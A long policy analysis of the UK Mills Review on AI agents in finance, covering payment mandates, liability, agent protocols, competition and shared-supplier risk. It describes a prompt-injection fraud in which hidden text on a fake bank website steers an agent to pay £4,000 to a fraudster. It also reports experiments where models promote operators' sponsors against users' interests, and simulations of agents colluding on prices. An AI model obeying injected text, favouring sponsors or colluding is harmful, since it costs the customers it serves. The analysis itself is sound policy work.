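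Each bank must be able to establish who she is and that the agent is hers. The United Kingdom has no register of companies that operate AI agents, so a bank cannot reliably tell her agent from an impostor. Mills points to Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital identity, and India, where 99.9% of adults have one, but does not propose a particular scheme for Britain. Even with a digital identity scheme, the bank would also need proof that she had authorised this agent.

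She provides that authority through a mandate, which limits what the agent may do and which she can withdraw. The bank has to check in real time that the mandate is still in force and covers the transfer. Open banking lets customers give other companies permission to see their accounts or make payments from them. With one form of it, variable recurring payments, a customer can already approve limits once and let a company make payments within them. Mills's claim that open banking cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks, because a person has to click "approve", is therefore too strong. But the customer normally fixes the recipient in advance, so the agent could use accounts she had listed but not a better one it had just found. Mondaq describes plans for an industry-owned body to extend these payments to utility bills and taxes.

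The assumption of a human approver matters most in the fourth block, payment execution. When a customer makes an online transfer, her bank usually asks for two proofs of identity, such as her phone and her fingerprint. It may also show her a fraud warning. An agent has no fingerprint, and a warning designed to make a person stop and think may have no effect on it.

A bank that does not know who is liable for another company's mistake will probably ask the customer to confirm every transfer herself, and the agent will lose most of its value. An audit trail would record what the agent did, on what authority and with what result. The customer would need it for a complaint, and the FCA could combine records to find agents that repeat the same error.

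### £4,000 goes to the wrong account

One night the customer's agent finds a savings account that pays 7% and sends £4,000 to it. The account belongs to a fraudster, who has copied a real bank's website and added hidden text telling AI agents where to send the money, a technique known as prompt injection. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar attack on a small business whose agent pays invoices. It identifies two ways a victim might recover the money and explains why neither clearly applies.

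The first is the refund for unauthorised payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment the customer did not consent to. She can consent in advance, so the bank may argue that she agreed to any transfer within her £5,000 limit. But if her mandate allowed payments only to accounts in her own name at authorised banks, the agent exceeded its authority and she has a good claim to the full £4,000. If she only told the agent to find the best rate, her claim is much weaker. Her claim could also fail if she had given the agent her banking password, because the bank might call that gross negligence.

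The second is the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. When the scheme began in October 2024, it covered losses of up to £85,000, allowed banks to deduct up to £100, and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. If the customer had seen the fake website and approved the transfer herself, she would probably have received at least £3,900, half from each bank.

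But the scheme covers a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this one deceived software while she was asleep. A court might decide that deceiving her agent amounted to deceiving her, much as lying to a company's employee can count as deceiving the company. Her bank would reply that software is not an employee. A customer can also lose her right to reimbursement if she is grossly negligent in ignoring her bank's warning that the name on the account does not match, but it is unclear whether she has ignored a warning that only her agent saw.

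A customer can also lose money without fraud. Suppose instead that the agent puts the £4,000 into a genuine one-year account at 4.5%, and the customer needs it back a month later. If the penalty for early withdrawal is 90 days' interest, she pays about £44. Neither refund applies, because the money went to the intended account and nobody deceived anyone. She would have to complain to the agent's provider, and could take the complaint to the Ombudsman only if the provider's service was regulated.

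| What happened to the £4,000 | Who probably pays | Customer's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid a fraudster in breach of a narrow mandate | Her bank, as an unauthorised payment | Nothing |
| The customer was deceived and approved the payment | The sending and receiving banks | Up to £100 |
| The agent paid a fraudster under a broad mandate, without asking | Unclear | Anything up to £4,000 |
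| The agent chose a genuine but unsuitable account | The customer, unless she has a claim against the provider | About £44 |

The result in the third row is perverse, because a customer who falls for a fake website may have better protection than one who delegated the decision and never saw the site. RUSI also reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer". The customer in this example could have unknowingly accepted such a transfer by giving her agent a vague instruction.

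### Recommendation 5 and its four routes

Mills asks the FCA to consider leading the development of a framework for AI agents in finance. It would set minimum requirements for mandates, link each agent to an identifiable person, explain who is liable and specify what records firms should keep. He wants to build it on existing regulation and offers four routes:

1. The FCA could develop a trusted agent protocol, a common set of technical and legal requirements that firms would have to follow when they built agents.
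2. An industry committee could write standards for agents as part of Open Finance, with input from regulators.
3. The FCA could work on common principles with international standard-setters.
4. Several British regulators could develop a protocol for the whole economy, possibly through the DRCF.

Mills prefers the second route. An agent that manages someone's savings, insurance and debts needs data from all three markets, and Open Finance is meant to provide it. Firms that joined would adopt the same standards for agents as for data, which should spread those standards widely. A protocol for payments alone would not achieve this. He calls the fourth route bolder but accepts that it might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity. He thinks the FCA could combine the third with work in the UK.

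Mills admits that the main drawback is time. According to a joint response to the government by the FCA and Payment Systems Regulator, the FCA planned to publish an Open Finance roadmap in early 2026 and have the regulatory foundations in place during 2027. Standards that savings providers and insurers use would presumably come later. Mills also hedges. He recommends the second route but concludes that the first two are the most viable and that the FCA could pursue them together.

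GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* supports the Open Finance route. GoCardless collects payments directly from bank accounts, so it would gain if agents used open banking instead of existing payment networks. The company says those networks cost British businesses about £1.5bn a year in fees.

The FCA could start with a small version of the first route, a mandate for transfers between a customer's own accounts, which needs no data about her pension or insurance. If the rules required banks to confirm that the receiving account was in her name before accepting an agent's instruction, the £4,000 fraud would probably have failed. The FCA could make this part of Open Finance later, since waiting for standards that cover every product would delay protection for the simplest use.

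### The payment industry's own protocols

Mills reports that Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions initiated by AI agents in one week of February 2026. Technology and payment companies are already writing standards for agents. Mills discusses efforts by Mastercard and Visa, a protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to other software. Google launched another, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025.

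| System | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard and Visa agent payments | Identify agents to shops and replace card numbers with restricted digital tokens | Payments outside the card networks |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Lets an agent complete a purchase with a participating shop | Most financial tasks other than buying things |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Records the customer's instructions in digitally signed mandates | Who must compensate her under British law |
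| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to data and tools, including those of payment companies | Strong proof of identity, clear mandates and audit standards |

Most of these efforts focus on shopping. Someone whose agent buys the wrong shoes by card can often dispute the payment through her card issuer, but she has no such right for a transfer between savings accounts. Google's signed mandates come closest to what Mills wants. They could prove that the customer had asked only for accounts in her own name, though a court or regulator would still have to decide the consequences.

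Mills worries that competing systems will leave customers with different rights on each platform, and that they may have to cancel an agent's authority in several places to stop it. Small firms would also have to pay to support more than one system. A bank could also adopt a voluntary standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, and still let outside agents see very little.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online shops. Most of the retailers were preparing for AI agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance to act. The survey is small, and the payments industry helped to produce it. Agents are a growing part of retail. According to RUSI, the department store John Lewis said that agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

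### Policy up to December 2026

The FCA at first emphasised its existing rules. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported Rusu saying that the FCA would use the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. On 25 March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether payment regulation had to change to support AI agents, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step beyond its earlier position. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* adds that the FCA was working on the question with the Treasury as part of a wider effort to modernise the payment rules.

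This need not contradict the FCA's policy of introducing no extra regulations for AI. The Consumer Duty does not address who initiates a transaction, whereas the payment rules often depend on it. The law firm Pinsent Masons also argues that agents fit badly with existing payment rules, and suggests ways to update the rules on consent and liability.

To deal with the same gap, the government's AI Adoption Plan promises a "trust framework" through a consultation on payment regulation, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*. This would cover legal liability, ways to identify agents, and standards for machines to prove their identity to one another. The FCA is also developing the framework that Rusu announced in October. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says it will cover identity, delegated authority, accountability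 and execution. The two projects overlap a good deal, and customers would gain little if the FCA and the Treasury defined a valid mandate differently.

In November the FCA told firms to prepare to deal with customers' AI agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. At the end of the month, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

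For now, each bank decides whether to deal with customers' agents. A cautious bank might refuse them all to avoid unclear liabilities. Some customers would then give their agents their passwords, and so lose the protection of the bank's controls and possibly their right to a refund.

### Cases that could settle the law

The Financial Ombudsman Service could provide the first useful answer on who is responsible for an AI agent's payments if it decides a complaint from someone whose agent paid a fraudster under a broad mandate. Its decisions do not bind the courts, but banks watch them closely.

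A court would probably begin with *Philipp v Barclays*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 abroad, and the court held that her bank had no duty to refuse instructions she had clearly given herself. It distinguished her case from one in which a person acting for the customer gives a dishonest instruction and the bank has good reason to be suspicious. In a case about an AI agent, the court would have to decide whether the agent's instruction counts as the customer's own. If it does, the customer's main hope of recovering the money is the reimbursement scheme, and the regulators should extend its wording to cover fraud against software that acts for a consumer.

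An enforcement case would be the best test of the Senior Managers Regime. If the FCA disciplined an executive for failing to track a supplier's updates, and a tribunal upheld the decision, firms would know that the present rules still work when AI acts alone. If the tribunal found that the executive had taken every reasonable step even though nobody could control the agent, Parliament would have reason to review the law. But the PRA did not fine Abarca until five years after TSB's failure, and agents could change a great deal in that time.

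The FCA could use its planned Agentic Policy Sprint to show the ten largest retail banks the same broad mandate and the same £4,000 fraud, and ask each whether it would refund the customer. If nine said yes, guidance could bring the tenth into line. But if only five did, the customer's protection would depend on which bank she used, and the regulators should change the rules without waiting for a court ruling.

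## Who will control the customer's route to financial products

An AI agent that can move a customer's money also determines which accounts she hears about. Mills argues that whoever runs the agent could gain power over the banks and insurers that want her business. Today a bank can reach her through advertising, a branch, a broker or a comparison site, and she usually sees several names before she chooses. If she asks an AI assistant for a better savings account, it may cut dozens of accounts down to two or three before she sees any. A bank that wants to be among them can build its own assistant, connect to someone else's, or make its products easy for assistants to find and rank.

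Mills writes in his executive summary that control of the AI customers talk to "may" become a major source of market power, but in the key findings of his competition chapter he writes that it "will". "May" fits the evidence better. In Yonder's survey, 37% of respondents had shopped for or switched vehicle insurance in the past year, but only 8% of those shoppers had used AI to help. For savings accounts the figures were 32% and 15%.

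An AI assistant's operator may influence a customer's shortlist, but it gains market power only if she finds it hard to switch, perhaps because the assistant came with her phone, or because it has a record of three years of her finances and a rival would have to start again. Otherwise, if she distrusts one chatbot's answer, she can ask another within a minute.

### Five places for the assistant

The Mills Review describes five models, which could all exist at once. The incentives in this table are partly inferred from how each kind of company earns its money.

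| Who runs the assistant | Who narrows the choice of providers | Likely incentive | Main competition concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone operating system | Apple or Google, among linked apps | Keep people on the phone and charge firms for access | Control of access, defaults and ranking |
| General-purpose AI app | The AI company, among linked firms | Earn subscriptions, advertising or referral fees | The same control, held by a company outside the regulatory perimeter |
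| Bank app | The bank, mostly among its own products | Keep the customer's money | She never sees better rivals |
| Comparison service | The service, among firms it has deals with | Earn commission on sales | The search looks wider than it is |
| Customer's own agent | The agent, within rules she sets | Depends on who built it and who pays | Firms may limit its access to data |

Suppose a customer has £10,000 in an account paying 1.5%, and the best rival account pays 4.5%. Moving would earn her another £300 a year, but her bank has less reason than anyone to tell her. Its app might instead suggest the bank's own 3% account, which would earn her an extra £150 and keep her from looking further. Mills thinks banks could eventually show the whole market in their apps, but doubts they will encourage customers to leave unless regulation, competition or customers' expectations push them to.

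A phone assistant could spread fastest. Mills cites Apple Pay and Google Pay as precedents, and they are good evidence of how quickly people take up a service built into their phones. But a digital wallet pays with a card the customer already has, so an assistant that picked the customer's next savings account would have far more influence over competition between banks.

AI companies are still working out how to earn money from financial questions. A company that earns £50 from a bank for each new account has an obvious reason to favour that bank, whereas a company funded by subscriptions has little reason to favour any. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, and said they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Mills expects that some AI companies may first offer information or comparison from outside the regulatory perimeter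 and make money from referrals later.

The customer's own agent could serve her best, because it could compare every firm in the same way and filter out manipulative prompts. But most such agents would run on a large company's model, so they would be less independent than they sound. Mills also suggests that the customer might be liable for her agent's choice of firm, whereas a comparison service might be liable for its own choices.

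### Three ways to connect

The customer sees one chat window however the assistant connects to financial firms, but the connection determines how many of them it can search.

With direct deals, each firm makes its own arrangement with an AI company. These deals are quick to set up and can work smoothly. But suppose 40 banks offer savings accounts and an AI company's assistant has deals with five of them. If each bank were equally likely to have the best account, the assistant could find it only one time in eight. It might do worse in practice, because large banks have the most bargaining power and often the least need to pay high rates.

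A private gateway is an intermediary that already connects to many firms, such as a comparison site. If it covered 25 of the 40 banks, the assistant's chances would rise to five in eight. The gateway's owner would still decide who could join, what they paid and how it ranked them.

Open standards let any qualifying firm or agent connect on similar terms, so all 40 banks could take part. The customer could also change assistants more easily, because a new one could use the same connections. The drawback is that Open Finance is still some way off. Large banks that had already signed direct deals would have little reason to speed it up, because it would give smaller rivals the same access.

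### What companies have launched

Direct deals have come first. Aviva launched an insurance app inside ChatGPT in March 2026, and NatWest followed in April with a service for home buyers. Each connects the user to one company. MoneySuperMarket, a comparison site, also has a ChatGPT app. Mills points out that one such connection can bring in products from many firms, though not all, so it combines a direct deal with a private gateway.

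In May, OpenAI began to let users link their financial accounts to ChatGPT, at first only in the United States and through Plaid, a company that gathers account data from many banks. This gives the chatbot more information about a customer but does not widen the range of products it can search. The American broker Robinhood has opened its service to customers' own agents. Of the services launched so far, this is the closest to the fifth model.

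Albu reports that in November the FCA was talking to companies that wanted to offer personal AI agents to British consumers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example. The launches show which route companies find easiest. They do not yet show that any AI company can dictate terms to a British bank, and Aviva can still sell insurance without ChatGPT.

### The case for stronger competition

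Optimists argue that AI agents could spare customers the effort of comparing products. Some respondents told Mills that firms that profit from habit or confusion would then lose most. A new bank paying 4.6% interest could top an agent's list without advertising on television, provided the agent included the bank in its search.

AI could also make such a bank cheaper to start. An entrant can use off-the-shelf tools and has no old computer systems to replace. Mills spoke to AI-native firms that had entered finance in other countries and gained market share from traditional competitors. The firms attributed this to how fast they operate. He does not name them or give their market shares, so the evidence is promising but anecdotal. Smaller firms told him that they benefit when large firms pay to try out new technology first, and that they can now adopt it sooner afterwards.

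Established firms have advantages too, including years of customer data, familiar names and money for testing. An FCA survey of advice firms found that 95% of large firms were using AI in the advice process or considering it, compared with 48% of small ones. Mills also cites the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Only the very largest established firms could access it and afford to test their systems against it.

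More comparison does not always bring better products. An agent can compare prices more easily than it can judge how an insurer treats people who claim. If agents picked the cheapest home insurance, an insurer could cut its premium by £30 and raise the excess, the part of a claim the customer pays, from £250 to £600. The FCA has already examined whether stronger price competition in insurance leads firms to introduce poorer products. Agents could reduce this problem if they read policies carefully, which people often do not do.

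### How shopping agents choose

Experiments give some idea of what agents do when they have a free choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had leading AI models shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how much each factor affected the models' choices.

Every model favoured products in the top row of the page, but the models differed in which columns they favoured. They generally chose cheaper and better-rated products, though price affected some models' choices much more than others'. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. When the researchers had another AI make small changes to a product's description, some sellers gained substantial market share without improving the product.

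The result on sponsored products is only partly reassuring. If agents penalise a savings account for its advertising label, a bank will prefer to pay for something unlabelled, such as a technical partnership or an endorsement.

When AI agents shop for customers, a fast reply can matter more than a good offer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers and colleagues simulated a market where AI agents acting for customers dealt with AI agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents came close to the best possible results when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. In finance, that would favour a large bank with an excellent technical connection over a building society whose system took ten seconds longer to reply. An agent's operator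 could largely fix this, if it wanted to, by making the agent wait for every quote.

Both experiments tested agents with no financial stake in the result. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose operator gained from promoting a sponsor. Most of the models put the operator's interest first in a range of situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time although it cost almost twice as much, and GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored alternatives 94% of the time.

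None of these experiments involved real customers choosing real financial products, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The bias towards the top row may disappear as models improve. Commercial bias is less likely to go away by itself, since a more capable model would presumably be better at promoting whatever its operator told it to.

### Personalised steering and pricing

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an AI agent may not be a "faithful servant". Websites already use countdown clocks and awkward cancellation forms to influence people, and AI could find out which trick works on each person. One customer might abandon a transfer when her bank's app mentions a loyalty bonus, while another might give up when he has to answer six questions. The app could then show the bonus only to her and the questions only to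 him.

This would be hard to detect, because no two customers would see the same thing. A researcher posing as a customer would learn only how the app treated that researcher. The FCA would need records of what the app showed thousands of people and what they did next.

Prices could vary in the same way. Suppose an insurer works out which drivers use agents that check the whole market. It might quote those drivers £400 and otherwise identical drivers £460. Since 2022 the FCA has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones, but that rule would not prevent different prices for two new customers. The insurer would have to justify the extra £60 as fair value under the Consumer Duty.

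Personalisation can also help people. A driver who covers 2,000 miles a year should pay less for insurance than one who covers 20,000, and an assistant with access to the driver's mileage could find a policy priced by the mile. Personalisation becomes a problem when firms base prices on how likely someone is to complain or leave.

### Brokers and comparison sites

Intermediaries have a lot of business to lose. Insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and around 90% of first-time buyers get their mortgage through a broker. Mills expects AI to shift much of the intermediaries' work to agents, platforms and companies that supply data, so customers who stop using one intermediary might come to depend on another.

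Comparison sites look more exposed than mortgage brokers, because an agent can ask the questions, collect the quotes and rank them, which is most of what a comparison site does. Their main protection is the connections they have built with insurers. MoneySuperMarket's ChatGPT app uses those connections, but if customers come to think of ChatGPT as the place to buy insurance, OpenAI could ask for a growing share of the commission.

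Many customers will probably still want a mortgage broker to talk to during a long and stressful purchase. Brokers may lose simpler work first, such as remortgaging for someone whose income has not changed. A broker who uses AI to prepare the paperwork could also serve more clients, so AI might reduce the number of brokers without replacing them all.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies can gain power by controlling the technology as well as the customer. Mills rates the supply of AI chips as highly concentrated and phone operating systems as a duopoly, but describes competition between model makers as fast-moving. That suggests the common worry about the power of a few model companies may be slightly misplaced, since a bank can threaten to replace OpenAI's model with Google's or Anthropic's but can't realistically stop serving customers who have iPhones.

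Replacing a model still costs money, because the bank has to test the new one and rebuild whatever it had adapted to the old one. The cost rises if the model has stored useful information about the bank's work. (Many firms sharing one supplier also creates a stability risk, which is a separate problem from high prices.)

### What the CMA can do

The CMA can already act against a deceptive agent under consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) guides businesses that use agents to recommend products or handle refunds. Ashurst's *Free agent?* adds that the CMA's power to fine companies applies whether a person or an AI agent misleads the customer. In its policy paper, the CMA uses the example of an agent that manages someone's shopping and finances. The business behind it should disclose the agent's limits and any commercial ties, and make it ask the user before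 taking high-risk actions.

Competition law covers agreements between firms and abuse of a dominant position, but it can be difficult to use against an intermediary. In 2020, for example, the CMA fined the comparison site Compare the Market £17.9m for contracts that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because the CMA had not proved that the contracts harmed competition. An AI company could demand the same terms from insurers, and the CMA would again need good evidence of their effects.

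Agents that set prices could learn to keep them high without anyone agreeing to it. Suppose three lenders' agents check one another's rates every hour. If one cuts its rate, the others match it within the hour. The cut wins hardly any customers, so the agents could learn not to cut rates. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents have fixed prices and colluded in simulations. The CMA says businesses remain responsible for prices their AI systems help to set, but competition law is harder to enforce when there is no agreement to find.

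The CMA's strongest tool is the digital markets regime, in force since January 2025, which lets it set conduct requirements for companies it designates as having entrenched market power. It has designated Google for its search service, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. In June 2026 it required Google to rank search results fairly and let users take their data elsewhere.

In September the CMA (2026) proposed that Google also offer a choice of search services when people first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and remind them of the choice every year. AI assistants could appear among the options if they met technical and security requirements. Google is contesting the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). OpenAI supports wider eligibility, while the search company DuckDuckGo fears that the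 method for allocating places would favour large AI apps. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and was analysing them, according to *Google’s general search services* (CMA, 2026). It expects to decide by the end of the year.

A choice screen would weaken the advantage of being preinstalled on the phone, which is probably the strongest advantage any operator has. It would not stop an assistant from ranking banks unfairly once the customer had chosen it. The CMA has not designated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so the fair-ranking rule does not bind it. When the CMA designated Google in 2025, it left out the Gemini assistant and promised to keep that under review. The regime therefore covers the phone model better than the AI app model, although British firms have so far launched their services in an AI app.

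The regulators have started to coordinate. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of companies that launch them. According to Loosemore, the DRCF complained in the letter that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". If a company signs its deals with banks before it talks to the CMA, the CMA will have to undo arrangements it could have influenced.

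### Signs of an open or a closed market

The simplest measure is how much of the market an assistant covers. Every quarter, the FCA or Which? could ask the most popular assistants 100 standard questions, such as where to put £10,000 for a year, and compare the answers with the best products on the market. The results would support the optimists if an assistant came within £10 of the best deal on 80 questions, and the pessimists if it did so on only 20 and kept naming the same partner firms.

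Researchers could ask the same questions before and after a bank signed a deal with an AI company. If the bank's share of recommendations rose from 5% to 30% with no change in its rates, the deal would be the likely cause. Some of the increase might come from a better data connection, so they would also need to check whether the assistant had access to information about the bank's products before the deal.

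The fees AI companies charge for each sale would show how much power they have. If AI companies compete for business from banks and insurers, fees should stay low. If fees rose every year and few firms felt able to leave, that would suggest one assistant had become unavoidable. The FCA can demand these figures from the firms it authorises, even where it cannot demand them from the AI company.

If small and recent entrants won a larger share of the savings accounts opened through assistants than of those opened elsewhere, AI would be helping them compete. A smaller share would suggest that assistants were sending customers to firms that were already large.

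The FCA could test personalised pricing by sending insurers pairs of applications that were identical except that one came through an AI agent. If the prices matched, people who never use AI would probably be benefiting from competition too. If the price without an agent stayed £60 higher, they would be paying for other customers' discounts.

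## Whether supervising firms one by one is enough

The FCA could look for personalised pricing by examining one insurer at a time. Mills thinks even the most careful firm-by-firm examination would miss some other AI risks, because those risks come from what firms have in common.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. If their systems make unrelated mistakes, all three will refuse only one in 1,000 of these applicants. If they use the same model in the same way, all three will refuse the same one in ten, who may be unable to borrow at all. A supervisor inspecting any one lender would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

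According to Mills, concentration exposes many firms to the same supplier, automation lets harm spread between them, and complexity hides the build-up. "None of it is visible firm ..." he writes. Regulators usually use "systemic risk" to mean a threat to financial stability. Mills uses the term more broadly, so it would cover harm to the self-employed applicants even if every lender stayed financially sound.

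He is less clear about how much supervision has to change. He writes under recommendation 2 that the authorities can continue managing AI's risks to financial services "through firm-level supervision and regular cross-authority coordination". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement unless coordination includes pooling data from many firms, which he proposes separately under recommendation 6.

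### Shared suppliers and models

The best recent evidence on firms' dependence on outside suppliers is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's joint survey with the FCA, published on 26 October. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances.

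The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). When the authorities last asked, in 2024, the top three companies made up 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers (Lewis Silkin, 2024). Such counts can miss shared dependence, because a bank might buy a fraud detector, a complaints tool and a lending tool from three companies that all build on the same laboratory's model.

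The survey is also fairly small, with 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered the full set of questions. Respondents described their own systems. The authorities warned against comparing results from different years too closely.

An outage is the simplest way for a shared supplier to cause trouble. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a major cloud failure hit numerous financial firms in October 2025. A bank can prepare by arranging a replacement supplier, but 20 banks might all arrange the same one. Each bank's plan could pass inspection even if the replacement lacked the capacity to serve them all at once. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is also concerned about precautionary shutdowns. A supplier that took a suspect service offline might disrupt as many firms as one whose service crashed.

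A changed model is harder to notice. A lender might receive 1,000 self-employed applications a month and usually refuse about 120. Chance alone often moves that figure by ten in either direction, so the lender would have little reason to investigate if an update raised refusals to 130. If the same update reached 40 such lenders, total monthly refusals would rise from 4,800 to 5,200. That increase is about six times the normal random variation in the total, so anyone able to combine the lenders' figures would see the problem within a month.

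Firms that share a model won't necessarily make the same decisions, because they give it different data, instructions and cut-off scores. Three credit reference agencies supply most of the market, so lenders were already relying on shared information long before AI agents. Mills shows that herding could happen, but not how much AI has added to it, because he does not measure how far British lenders' decisions already overlap.

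In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee had similarly warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. Those firms might lend too freely to one group in good years and all withdraw in bad ones, which would deepen a downturn.

Trading agents could also affect one another. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school. In it, programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, however, do not let AI decide trades. In the October survey, 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades,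 start payments or approve customer outcomes. Herding among autonomous agents is therefore mostly a future risk, unlike dependence on suppliers, which is a risk already.

### Which suppliers the Treasury has designated

By December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies under the Critical Third Parties regime. The first four came under oversight on 13 July, a week after Mills reported. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). BlackRock was included because it supplies investment technology to other institutions.

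The list includes the main cloud companies but no specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, so its request was only partly met. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but their designation does not automatically bring those models under oversight, because the regime covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic.

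The regulators can demand information from a designated company and make rules for its critical services. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists other possible requirements, including scenario tests, self-assessments, and incident reports to both the regulators and the affected firms. However, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that oversight is limited to the resilience of the services. That limited oversight suits an outage much better than a lending model that stays online but starts wrongly refusing applicants. Mills suggests that the FCA ask the government for wider powers under the regime.

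An AI developer could still join the list, but not quickly. HM Treasury (2024) expected to take about six months to decide on each recommendation from the regulators, so if they recommended an AI company in January 2027, a decision would probably come in July. From 2027, firms will have to report more about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. This should help the regulators choose which companies to recommend. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are also consulting until 19 January on how to recover the cost of oversight.

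The European Union may act sooner. When Linklaters wrote, it had designated 19 technology suppliers under its equivalent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to come under direct oversight. If the EU designated a developer that British banks also used, the British authorities could learn from the EU's tests but could not order their own.

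### Agents that move savings

Agents could also cause problems by doing exactly what their customers want. If they got savers one more percentage point of interest on the £300bn in low-interest accounts, banks and building societies would have to pay an extra £3bn a year. They could accept lower profits, cut their costs or charge borrowers more.

A small building society might have £900m of mortgages, an annual profit of £5m and £300m of members' savings in low-interest accounts. Paying one percentage point more on those savings would cost £3m a year, over half its profit. To recover the full amount from borrowers, the society would have to raise its average mortgage rate by a third of a percentage point, or about £670 a year on a £200,000 loan. It could not raise the rate on fixed deals until they ended, so for a few years either new borrowers would pay more or the society would earn less.

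A large bank can also earn money from cards and business loans, and can borrow more easily in financial markets. Building societies have fewer alternatives, since the law requires them to raise at least half their funding from members' savings. Mills asks regulators to pay particular attention to mutuals and credit unions, but does not assess how many might have to merge. A society that already pays good rates could still benefit by attracting savers who had never heard of it.

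Fast withdrawals are a separate danger. When an agent moves £10,000 between two banks, the money stays in the banking system, but the first bank has to replace it. British liquidity rules assume that only about 5% of a bank's most stable retail deposits would leave during a month-long crisis, partly because most customers are slow to act. Agents that check rates every night would act faster. Customers can already move quickly without agents, and in March 2023 they withdrew $42bn from Silicon Valley Bank in a day.

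Much of that money belonged to businesses and was uninsured. The British compensation scheme protects up to £120,000 of a saver's deposits at each bank, so an agent managing an ordinary saver's money would have little reason to withdraw it from a weak bank. The agent might still move the money for a slightly better rate, and thousands of agents with similar instructions might do so on the same night.

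Mills writes that constant movement of money could change savings markets "in theory", but that this depends on reliable arrangements for agents and on enough people using them. In Yonder's survey, 20% of respondents would let AI manage saving and investing within set rules. If those people held 20% of the £300bn and their agents moved all of their share, £60bn would move and banks would pay another £600m a year in interest. Only about 2% of respondents had given AI ongoing access to any data, accounts or software for help with their finances. On the same assumptions, £6bn would move and banks would pay another £60m a year.

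Banks would also respond. Mills expects more loyalty schemes and bundled products, and banks could offer their best rates only on accounts that require notice before withdrawals. Banks therefore seem more likely to face higher funding costs than a sudden run, and those costs would probably rise over several years, which would give the PRA warning.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

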